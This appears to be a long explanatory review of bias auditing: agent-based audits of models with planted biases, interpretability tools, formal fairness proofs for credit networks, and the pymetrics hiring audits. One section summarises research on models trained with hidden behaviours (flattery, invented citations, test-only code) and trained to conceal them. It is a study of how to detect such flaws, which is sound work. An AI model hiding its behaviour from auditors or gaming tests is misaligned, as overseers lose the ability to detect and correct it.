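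A more persistent agent might have done better. Without tools, this one used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns and never ran out. It averaged 4.1 turns on the age models and 3.1 on the race models. When a tool was available, the agent asked for sparse-autoencoder features in 61% of audits, the Jacobian lens in 56% and steering in 25%. The scores therefore reflect what this agent does with the tools more than what a patient expert could find. Because all 163 models were biased, the scores also don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report bias in a fair model.

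### Evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues had already seen something similar in AuditBench, a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the model, either mildly or more strongly, to avoid disclosing it. The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any of them was right.

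| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continue a piece of raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continue a reply that the auditor has begun | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked because an extra language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by nearly four points compared with using no tool.

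One of the 14 behaviours is close to discrimination. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treats everybody else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this. With a black-box tool that makes the model write the user's next message, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model repeatedly wrote messages from users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

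A tool can produce the right evidence and still not improve the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations:

- Agents often leave a tool alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.
- Agents follow false leads. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those. The lithium episode is much the same.
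- Agents miss the meaning of good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

A human expert or a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might avoid all three mistakes. But an auditor who gets access to a model's activations should plan for the work of interpreting them. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the outputs of their internal tools in several stages before the agent could use them.

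### A racial association that nobody planted

Ahsan and Wallace looked for racial bias in two of Google's Gemma-2 models, neither of which had a planted bias. They ran the hospital discharge notes of Black and white patients through each model, recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active, and trained a probe to predict race from those features. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. The most predictive feature was active on "Black" and "African American", and on some conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds.

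The researchers then strengthened this feature while the models judged whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason, even though the models had to state the patient's race at the top of each reply.

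These very large effects show that the association exists and can change an answer, but they don't mean that the models would judge real Black patients this way. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on a separate sample of notes, so the test favoured a large effect.

On more realistic tasks, the race features explained little of the bias. The models weighed evidence for a diagnosis or decided whether a patient in pain should get medication, and their answers shifted when only the stated race changed. Switching off all the race features left this gap between races unchanged in three of five tests and shrank it slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases, information about race may be spread across many features and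 mixed with clinical concepts.

The sparse autoencoder revealed a link between race and both violence and prison, which an auditor might not have thought to test. But Ahsan and Wallace knew from the start that they were looking for race, while the auditor of an unfamiliar model may not know which bias to look for.

### Planted and learned biases

A planted bias may differ from one that a model picks up in ordinary training, so the results of all the scored audits may not carry over to real cases. Short, concentrated training could leave traces in the activations that an auditor would never see in a real case. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limitations of AuditBench.

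Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the different versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with several tools that examine a model's internals, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditing model working from the oracle's answers identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. It succeeded about 11% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into a stage of the audited model's normal training, which is closer to how a real bias would arise, and 16% of the time when the audited model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

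Most of the better results also depended on comparing the model with a copy from before the quirk was planted. Such a copy usually doesn't exist when a bias came from the original training data. The tools in the medical audits did not use this comparison, so at least that advantage did not inflate their scores.

Crude training can also make a flaw harder to find. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues for more natural model organisms, and Wang and colleagues point out that damaged models behave less like the ones auditors care about. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens. The lens revealed more of the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Among the medical models, the effect depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens showed more of the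 bias in race models that had kept more medical accuracy, but less in gender models that had kept more of their ability to chat. So no simple correction would turn an audit's score on planted biases into a prediction of how well it would find learned ones.

Two other differences suggest that the medical audits were easier than real ones. The race models' output usually disclosed the use of race, whereas Claude's did not in the hiring decisions that Karvonen and Marks examined. The planted biases were also far stronger than those measured in recent audits. Fifteen turns are enough to test seven pairs of cases. If switching the patient's race changes 30% of a model's answers, the smallest gap that the pass marks allow for the race models, the chance that at least one pair differs is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%. If the switch changes only 3% of answers, about the size of the largest hiring gap that Gao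 and colleagues found, the chance is 19%, and one difference in seven pairs could easily be due to chance.

An auditor looking for a bias that small needs hundreds or thousands of pairs, and can test that many for only a few suspected biases. Internal tools might still help auditors choose which biases to test, as the sparse autoencoder did with race and violence. The case for honesty steering is weaker, since it made agents worse at finding even strong, deliberately planted flaws.

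## Credit and income networks: proving fairness for every possible applicant

An auditor who finds no bias in a few thousand pairs of applications could still miss bias in others. Some researchers try to avoid this gap by proving a statement about every input a network could receive. So far this is practical mainly for small networks with a fixed list of inputs, such as those that predict credit risk or income from a form.

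Researchers usually try to prove individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same decision. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses the simplest version, in which a network is fair if changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision for any possible input. A familiar way to test this is to submit an application twice with only that attribute changed. A single pair with different decisions disproves fairness, but a proof has to cover everyone who could apply, and testing more pairs can't do that.

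### A bias that eleven tests miss

Suppose a lender's network has a single unit. The input x is a financial score from 0 to 1, and a is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The network computes

$$s = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.05a)$$

and approves the loan when s is at least 0.52. ReLU is the usual name for the step that replaces a negative result with zero.

An auditor tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each time with both values of a. The network makes the same decision for both applicants in all eleven pairs. At 0.5 it refuses both, with results of 0.5 and 0.45, and at 0.6 it approves both, with results of 0.6 and 0.55. But for any x from 0.52 up to 0.57, it approves the applicant if a is 0 and refuses if a is 1. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the decision depends on a for one applicant in 20.

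A finer grid would catch this, but grids are impractical for real forms. With 13 inputs and eleven values for each, the auditor would need about 35 trillion tests.

Exact checking works because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. The unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of x − 0.05a, so two short calculations cover every possible applicant. When x is below 0.05, both applicants score far below 0.52 and the lender refuses both. When x is 0.05 or more, the unit is on for both, and they score x and x − 0.05. The decisions differ exactly when x ≥ 0.52 and x − 0.05 < 0.52, which means x is at least 0.52 but below 0.57.

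Each unit can be on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. That is 1,024 for ten units and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Many never occur, but the checker still has to rule them out.

### Checking whole networks

Fairify gives two copies of a network to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The copies receive the same inputs apart from the protected attribute, and the solver searches for a case where their outputs differ. Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks with 10 to 318 units, most of them from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share code. The networks predicted whether a bank's client would open a term deposit, whether a borrower was a bad risk, or whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the main tests, the protected attribute was age for the deposit networks, sex for the credit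 networks and race for the income networks.

With a limit of 30 hours, the solver alone could decide only one of the 25 networks. Fairify makes the problem easier by dividing the possible applicants into boxes, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within a box, many units can never switch on. In the one-unit network, if a is 1 and x is at most 0.04, the unit's input is at most −0.01, so the program can delete the unit without changing any result for applicants in that box. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also deletes units that stayed off for 1,000 simulated applicants. Any proof then applies only to the trimmed copy, and Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer deploy that copy instead.

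Fairify reached a verdict on 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each. With an hour and smaller boxes, it reached a verdict on three of the remaining six. One of the three networks still undecided had only 40 units, so size is not the only obstacle.

Fairify found a violation in all 22 networks it decided, so it certified none as fair. The run times therefore mostly measure how long it took to find a counterexample. One box with a violation is enough to fail a network, but to certify one the solver must clear every box, and the income networks had 16,000 of them. In the 318-unit network, the solver had got through only 6% of the boxes when its half hour ran out.

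Networks that receive the same verdict of "unfair" can also differ greatly. Fairify found a violation by sex in 195 of 201 boxes for one German credit network, which had 23 units, and in 2 of 201 for another, which had 24. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises verifiers of this kind because they cannot tell an important counterexample from a trivial one. Counting boxes helps a little, but a box may contain many real applicants or none. One of Fairify's counterexamples was a pair of 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week and differed only in race. To learn how many people a violation affects, an auditor still needs data about who applies.

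Biswas and Rajan also tried a stricter version, in which the two people may differ slightly in another input, such as by five years of age. Every network that Fairify reached a verdict on failed this too, but it is hard to see how a useful network could pass. If people from different groups who are five years apart must always get the same decision, then so must people ten years apart, and so on across the whole range, so any network in which age ever changes a decision will fail.

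### A certificate for one applicant

Proving fairness for one person at a time is easier. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes global individual fairness, which covers the whole range of inputs, from local individual fairness, which covers inputs close to a given person's. *NNV3* (2026) checked local fairness on US census data. When only the protected attribute could change, it certified fairness for 87% to 89% of the people sampled, in under 0.8 seconds each. The share fell as the other inputs were allowed to vary more.

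*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a number instead of a pass or fail. This number, the certificate, measures how far the applicant's other inputs can move, whatever the protected attribute, before the decision changes. In the one-unit network, an applicant with x = 0.65 is 0.13 above the cut-off if a is 0 and 0.08 above it if a is 1, so the certificate is the smaller distance, 0.08. An applicant with x = 0.55 gets zero because changing a alone reverses the decision.

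A bank can calculate this number from its weights, but it may not want to publish them, and the applicant has no reason to trust the bank's claim without proof. FairProof addresses this with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a string computed from the weights that reveals nothing about them, and the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

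Before launch, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights. The architecture is public. For each applicant, the bank then proves that the committed network made the decision and that the true certificate is at least as large as the stated one. It proves a lower limit because proving the exact distance would take much longer.

On the German credit data, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kilobytes long. The networks were tiny, with at most ten units in their hidden layers. FairProof searches through a network's linear pieces, which Yadav and colleagues concede may be impractical for very large models. The certificate also does not establish how large its number must be to count as fair, or whether the bank approves one group more often than another.

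*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that encloses each unit's output between two straight lines and carries these limits through the network to the final output, instead of searching the pieces. The computation grows much more slowly with network size than that search does, but the limits may be too loose to prove a true claim, so a failed proof is not evidence of bias.

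PANDA took under six minutes to prove that small changes to an image would not change the answers of networks with 2.9 million weights that read handwritten digits. Its only fairness test took 35 seconds and used a FairProof income network with hidden layers of eight and two units. The proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues checked the effect of rounding by experiment but did not prove it harmless.

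### Proving a small gap between groups

A bank can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that its selection rates are similar across groups. In *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), the bank commits to its network and a test dataset, chooses a separate threshold for each group, and proves that the gap in selection rates on that dataset is below an agreed limit. It then serves customers as usual, and each customer sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the decision, neither of which the auditor can read.

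At the audit, the bank proves that the gap across all of these decisions is below the limit. The auditor also picks a random sample from each group. For every decision in the sample, the bank must prove that the committed network made it and that the bank's record matches the customer's. If false records have changed the gap by ε, the chance that a sample of ν decisions per group misses all of them is at most

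$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 decisions per group, a bank that misstated the gap by one percentage point would escape detection in about one in 190 million audits. A bank that misstated it by a quarter of a point would escape 0.9% of the time. The sample does not need to grow with the number of customers, which limits the work an audit requires. For a network with 130 weights, the system added 0.23 seconds per customer and needed just over an hour and a half of computing for a million decisions. For a network with 42.5 million weights, the researchers estimated 9.7 seconds per decision, or about 112 days for a million, but did not run the test.

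OATH does not prove individual fairness, and using a separate threshold for each group can violate it. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6, two applicants who differ only in their group and both score 0.55 get opposite decisions. OATH's guarantee assumes that customers give true information, that the bank cannot invent customers, and that nobody colludes.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covered a network with 47 million weights, with a proof that took 343 seconds on a laptop. It handled a network this large by calculating an upper limit on the gap between groups instead of running applicants through the network. The calculation uses the network's weights, each group's average for every input, and how far individuals vary from that average.

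The proved limits are too loose to rule anything out. Three income networks had actual gaps of 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007, but their proved limits were 98, 57 and 55, and a gap between two rates can never exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing a network's score with those of others of the same design, since fairer networks got lower scores. That may be useful, but the proof then establishes only that the bank calculated the score correctly, and the link between the score and fairness is a correlation from a few experiments.

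| System | What it checks | Largest network tested for fairness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Rajan | Every possible applicant | 318 units, violation found | Under 30 minutes |
| Yadav and colleagues | One applicant | 130 weights | About 4 minutes per applicant |
| Zhong and colleagues | One applicant | 130 weights | 35 seconds per applicant |
| Franzese and colleagues | Gap in selection rates | 130 weights | About 1.6 hours per million decisions |
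| Zhang and colleagues | Loose upper limit on the gap | 47 million weights | 343 seconds |

The 47 million in the last row is therefore not comparable with the other sizes. Even that network is about 170 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller language models in the hiring audits. A language model also reads free text, which has no single field for race that a solver could change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (July 2026), a survey, reports that formal methods can produce certificates but usually face limits on size, so auditors of large models typically rely on tests guided by rules of thumb.

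### Whether the audited network is the deployed one

Developers can make the models and explanations they show auditors look fairer than the system they deploy. Fairify doesn't protect against this, because its result applies only to the network the auditor received. A commitment lets the auditor tie the result to later decisions. FairProof gives every applicant a proof that refers to the same commitment, so applicants can tell that the bank used one network for all of them. OATH requires far less computation per customer, but it guarantees only that the committed network made all but a small share of the decisions.

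FairZK's proof covers only the score of the committed network, and the bank would have to prove separately that this network made each decision. Such proofs exist for much larger models. Zhang and colleagues cite zkLLM, which can prove in 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion weights produced a particular answer. This might be practical for a disputed loan, but hardly for every application.

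A bank needs a new commitment and fairness proof each time it retrains its network, which would burden firms that retrain every day. The commitment also covers only the network, not the rest of the bank's decision process.

### Proxies in a network that passes

If the lender removes a from the one-unit network, leaving s = ReLU(x), no applicant's decision can depend on a. The network is then individually fair by Fairify's definition.

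But the score x may be a proxy for group membership. Suppose it depends partly on years at the current address, and that scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.52, which is 60% of group A and 35% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold.

If a had been 1 for group A, making the network individually fair would have widened the gap. Under the original network, members of group A would have needed a score of 0.57, so the lender would have approved 54% of them and still 35% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.65.

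### Decisions that depend on a few training labels

All of these proofs take the trained weights as given. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) ask whether changing a few labels in the training data would have changed a person's result. An auditor can ask this even about people who pass the usual check because their decision does not change with their protected attribute.

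Trying every set of labels is impossible, because with 10,000 training records there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten. The method therefore ranks the records by how much their labels are likely to affect the person's result. One ranking uses a simple linear model to estimate each label's influence. The other favours records that activate the same units in the network as the person's record. The program changes the highest-ranked labels, retrains the network and checks whether the decision has reversed.

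The tests covered more than 1,000 people from seven datasets. In the German credit data, changing one label reversed the result for 38 of 182 people. In the four largest datasets, where the program could change up to 0.1% of the labels, it reversed the result for 9% to 22% of people. Changing labels at random, with the same limit on attempts, reversed 2.5% to 7.5%, so for some people even random changes were enough. The search took up to about 200 seconds per person on average, mostly for retraining.

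A reversal means that the decision depended on a handful of records, but those records may be accurate. An auditor would have to investigate them, for example by checking whether a past borrower marked as a bad risk had failed to repay. The search relies on rules of thumb, so it may miss a reversal in a large dataset. Running it requires the training data and the means to retrain the network, which is far more access than a bank gives an applicant under FairProof.

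## The pymetrics hiring system: a code audit and a study of outcomes

Companies rarely let outsiders retrain their models or see the data behind them. In 2020 pymetrics, a US company that screened job applicants with online games, let a team of academics do both. It later gave a second team the system's recommendations on more than three million applicants. The models in the 2020 audit were support vector machines, which are simpler than neural networks, but the case is useful because the same system went through both a technical audit and an outcome audit. The technical audit concluded that the software enforced the four-fifths rule as the company had promised. The outcome audit found that recommendations for about a tenth of the positions it analysed fell short of that rule for Black applicants, which is compatible with the first finding.

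### From games to a recommendation

An employer that hired pymetrics first asked its successful employees in a role to play 12 games, which pymetrics had designed to measure qualities such as attitude to risk. The games produced 64 numbers per player, called traits. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics then used three sets of players. The employees, usually 50 to 100 people, served as examples of success. A sample of earlier players, chosen to resemble the likely applicants, served as the comparison. A third set, the "bias group", usually contained more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race, with each demographic group equally represented.

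A support vector machine finds the boundary between two sets of examples that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Here it separated the successful employees from the comparison players, and applicants who played more like the employees got higher scores. A simple model was a reasonable choice because there were so few employees to learn from.

The software tried many combinations of traits to find a model that was accurate and passed similar shares of each group. It calculated each model's impact ratios on the bias group, for both sexes and five racial and ethnic groups. In the final test, a model's lowest ratio had to be at least 0.8 both with the pass mark at the 50th percentile of scores and with it at the 70th. The company released no model if none met this requirement.

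### A paid audit with the company's consent

Wilson and colleagues call their work a cooperative audit. The auditors come from outside, but the company agrees to the audit and gives them access that outsiders normally lack. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson contrasts this with permissionless audits, which researchers carry out without the company's knowledge or permission. Cooperative auditors can examine the code, but the company has a say in what they examine, and in this case pymetrics also paid for the work.

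Under its contract with Northeastern University, where the auditors worked, pymetrics paid the university, not the auditors personally, $104,465 in three instalments. All of it arrived before the auditors delivered their findings, so the company could not make payment depend on a good result. But an auditor who hopes for more paid work still has some reason to keep clients happy, whatever the payment schedule. Wilson and colleagues had considered working for free, but decided that this would set a precedent only well-funded auditors could follow and would exploit the graduate students on the team.

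Pymetrics had 30 days to review the findings before publication. It could fix problems and have the fixes mentioned, and it could have confidential information removed, but it could not edit the text or block publication. The contract, budget and final report are public, although the report omits a section on model training that the company considered confidential. The auditors wrote the report alone but wrote the 2021 paper with four pymetrics employees. According to the paper, these employees did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

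The auditors tried to keep their tests secret from pymetrics, but the work plan attached to the contract described one of them, in which they would train models on samples where all or 90% of the people were white men. The company could have prepared for that test, though there is no evidence that it did.

For the audit, pymetrics supplied eight notebooks, documents that combine code with its results and the programmer's notes. One was the blank template that the company's data scientists filled in for each new client. Six came from completed projects. The company picked five of these at random from the previous six months, and the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last notebook, also from a completed project, came with all the data used to train and test the model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They worked on a virtual computer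 that pymetrics provided. At the end, they watched one of the company's data scientists build and release a model, to confirm that the code they had been given matched what the company used.

### What the code audit found

The auditors first read the code and confirmed that it calculated impact ratios as the company's documents described, for both sexes and all five racial and ethnic groups. They also looked for direct discrimination and found none, since the training data contained no demographic information or obvious proxies such as postcodes.

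The auditors then tried to get a biased model past the checks. They imagined a dishonest employer who could submit any game data, such as data from white men only, or from one employee who played 50 times and posed as 50 people. Every path through the code led to the bias test. The attacks failed because the software either found a model that passed the test or failed to produce one.

Nothing in the code stopped a dishonest or careless pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model, and the live system did not test it again. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and on a second data scientist, who reviewed each model before release. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard because releasing a biased model on purpose would take two people.

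The auditors also examined whether the preparation of the data could distort the bias test. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, and many traits differed between groups, so the median could misrepresent Black players. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' own report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, compared seven ways of filling gaps. The auditors took the 8,120 players in the bias group who had complete data, deleted some of the values and checked how well each method restored the original pattern. The company's method did worst, but when the auditors filled the gaps by the other methods and retested the company's model, it still met the four-fifths rule at every pass mark up to the 80th percentile.

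The report also describes a new model, trained with a different method of filling gaps, that had a clearly better impact ratio at the 80th percentile but identified only 68% of successful employees, compared with 75% for the original. The paper written with the company's employees leaves out these figures. It says that the auditors could not find a model that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance". That is defensible if it means that no model was better on both measures, but someone who read only the paper would not learn about the trade-off.

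Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, within agreed limits. They had promised not to question the four-fifths rule or the company's list of groups, and they did not test combined groups such as Black women. They made no claim about models customised for particular clients or about whether the games predict performance at work. They also did not audit the company's back-testing, which checked the pass rates of actual applicants.

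### Four years of real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The data included each applicant's game data, score and recommendation, and their race and sex where they had stated them. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics resembled Northeastern's. The company could review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but had no veto over the findings.

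The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as the company did when it published results. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), an outside audit of pymetrics, used a similar cut-off of 50 or above. With the 0.5 cut-off, the system did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The employer made the final decision, but positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, so a recruiter probably never looked at most of the people the system had not recommended.

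For each position, the researchers calculated every racial group's impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 counted as adverse impact only if the difference was also statistically significant, which they judged with this formula:

$$z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{top}}} + \frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

Here s is a group's selection rate and n is its number of applicants. The label "top" marks the group with the highest rate, and p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator estimates how far apart the two rates would typically be by chance. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant.

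Suppose a job attracts 200 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and the system recommends 120 and 80 of them. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. The combined rate is 0.5, the denominator of z is 0.05, and z is 0.2/0.05 = 4, far above the cut-off. If only 20 people from each group had applied and the system had recommended 12 and 8, the impact ratio would be the same, but z would be 1.26, which is below the cut-off, so the position would not count.

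Another problem is that some of the hundreds of positions tested will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and sets a limit on that probability for each rank, equal to 0.05 times the rank divided by the number of tests. For the 100th of 772 positions, the limit is about 0.0065. The method finds the last result in the ranking that is within its limit, and accepts it and every result ranked above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

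| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Divided by the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions analysed | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

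The pooled figures pass comfortably, as they had in the company's earlier research, but many individual positions fail. The positions that fail for Black candidates make up a tenth of the total but drew a quarter of Black candidates' applications. If the system had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the failing positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates.

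The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although the researchers' popular summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives them as shares of applicants. The shares of applicants were higher, as 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one affected position.

Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women at 1.8% of positions and men at 0.1%. But 44% of applications from Black women went to positions where Black women faced adverse impact relative to the combination of race and sex with the highest selection rate. The code audit had excluded such combinations by agreement, on the grounds that US regulators do not treat them as separate protected groups.

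The correction makes the count more cautious, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected result. However, the test treats the top group at each position as if the researchers had picked it in advance, when it is whichever group did best there, and a group can do best partly by luck. Correcting for the number of positions does not fix this, so some of the borderline cases may be weaker than they look.

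### How pooling hides a disparity

In the example, the job with 120 and 80 recommendations has adverse impact on group B. Suppose the same employer has a second job with the figures reversed.

| | Group A | Group B | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.67 |
| Second job | 80 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |

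One group is at a disadvantage in each job, but the total across jobs looks equal. In a similar example from Stanford HAI, a system often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the team had found roughly this pattern.

The published figures suggest that pooling more often masked a few large gaps by averaging them with many small ones than by offsetting them with gaps in the opposite direction. Only four of 877 positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so few jobs can have strongly favoured Black applicants over white ones. Suppose an employer has ten jobs, each with 200 applicants from each group, and the system recommends 120 applicants from group A for every job. It recommends 114 from group B for nine of the jobs, but only 72 for the tenth. The impact ratio is 0.6 for the tenth job but 0.92 for all ten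 together, so the pooled figure passes even though no job favours group B.

Pooling positions hid adverse impact even within a single occupational group. In computing and mathematical jobs, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group where the pooled ratio for any race fell below 0.8.

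Pooling can also create a gap between groups that exists at no single job. For example, one job might have an acceptance rate of 80% for both groups and another a rate of 20% for both. If 300 people from group A apply to the first job and 100 to the second, and the numbers are reversed for group B, the pooled acceptance rates are 65% for group A and 35% for group B.

US guidelines measure adverse impact job by job because they are meant to identify discrimination by an employer. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call an analysis that pools a vendor's whole business improper or at least incomplete, though New York City's official guidance on bias audits appears to call for one. Treating applicants for nine jobs fairly does not help someone who applies for a tenth. A pooled figure can still help a buyer compare vendors if the results for each job appear beside it.

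### How both audits can be right

The code audit established that each standard model had to meet the four-fifths rule on the bias group before release. The outcome study measured the same ratio among real applicants. The two ratios can differ if the Black players in the bias group played differently from the Black people who applied for a particular job, and the same applies to every other group. The equal numbers in the bias group do not explain the difference, because an impact ratio compares rates within groups and does not depend on the groups' sizes.

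Suppose a model passes 80% of fast players and 20% of slow ones. In the bias group, half the members of each racial group are fast, so the model passes 50% of both and the impact ratio is 1. At one bank, 70% of the applicants from group A are fast, compared with 40% of those from group B. The same model passes 62% of group A and 44% of group B there, so the ratio falls to 0.71 even though the code has not changed and the test before release worked as intended.

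Wilson and colleagues recognized this risk and wrote that they could not directly audit whether the bias group was representative, since it contained only people who had applied to the company's past clients and had chosen to state their race and sex. They were partly reassured by evidence from pymetrics, such as the fact that the bias group included people from 191 countries and that the company had built models for 16 of the 23 major occupational groups. But a varied pool can still differ from the applicants for a particular job.

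The search for a fair model may have widened the difference a little. The software favoured models with small gaps on the bias group, but some of those gaps would have been small partly by luck and would tend to be larger for new people.

The auditors also had only seven completed notebooks, and the full data for only one, whereas the outcome study covered 555 models. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact on Black applicants, an auditor who measured real outcomes at seven randomly chosen positions would have about a 46% chance of finding no position with adverse impact. The outcome data also included positions from before and after the 2020 audit, and may have included customised models, which the auditors had made no claim about.

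The company used back-testing to address mismatches between the bias group and real applicants. pymetrics (2023) said that it checked models frequently after release because the applicant pool could strongly affect the results. It told the auditors that it retired and replaced any model that failed. The contract describes what is apparently the same process as an internal review, typically done once a model had been live for 12 months. By then, thousands of people might have applied. The work plan included walking the auditors through this review, but the final audit left it out, and the outcome study did not examine it. So there is no independent evidence of how many of the affected positions the company noticed, or how soon it replaced their models.

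The code audit was sound within its scope, but its summary went further than the evidence in stating that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The auditors had shown this only for one fixed set of people. An employer could easily have thought it applied to its own applicants, especially since vendors use "audit" loosely. HR Brew (2022) compared three hiring vendors that all said they had audits. pymetrics had hired computer scientists to test its engineering, HireVue had hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and Humanly had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for offensive language.

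### Rejection by every employer

The outcome study also examined whether different employers repeatedly rejected the same applicant, a harm that an audit of one employer would miss. pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, including applications to other employers. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other. Few people applied to two employers with the same model, but similar models could also reject the same person repeatedly.

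Among people who applied to four positions, the system rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and the system rejected 4% of them, or about 21 people, from all ten.

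It is harder to say how much of this came from sharing a vendor. Employers with separate tests would also tend to reject the same weak candidates, and the researchers had no measure of how good anyone was. For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline's team had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that make real people's results similar from one employer to the next. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to how the pymetrics applicants would have fared under separate vendors.

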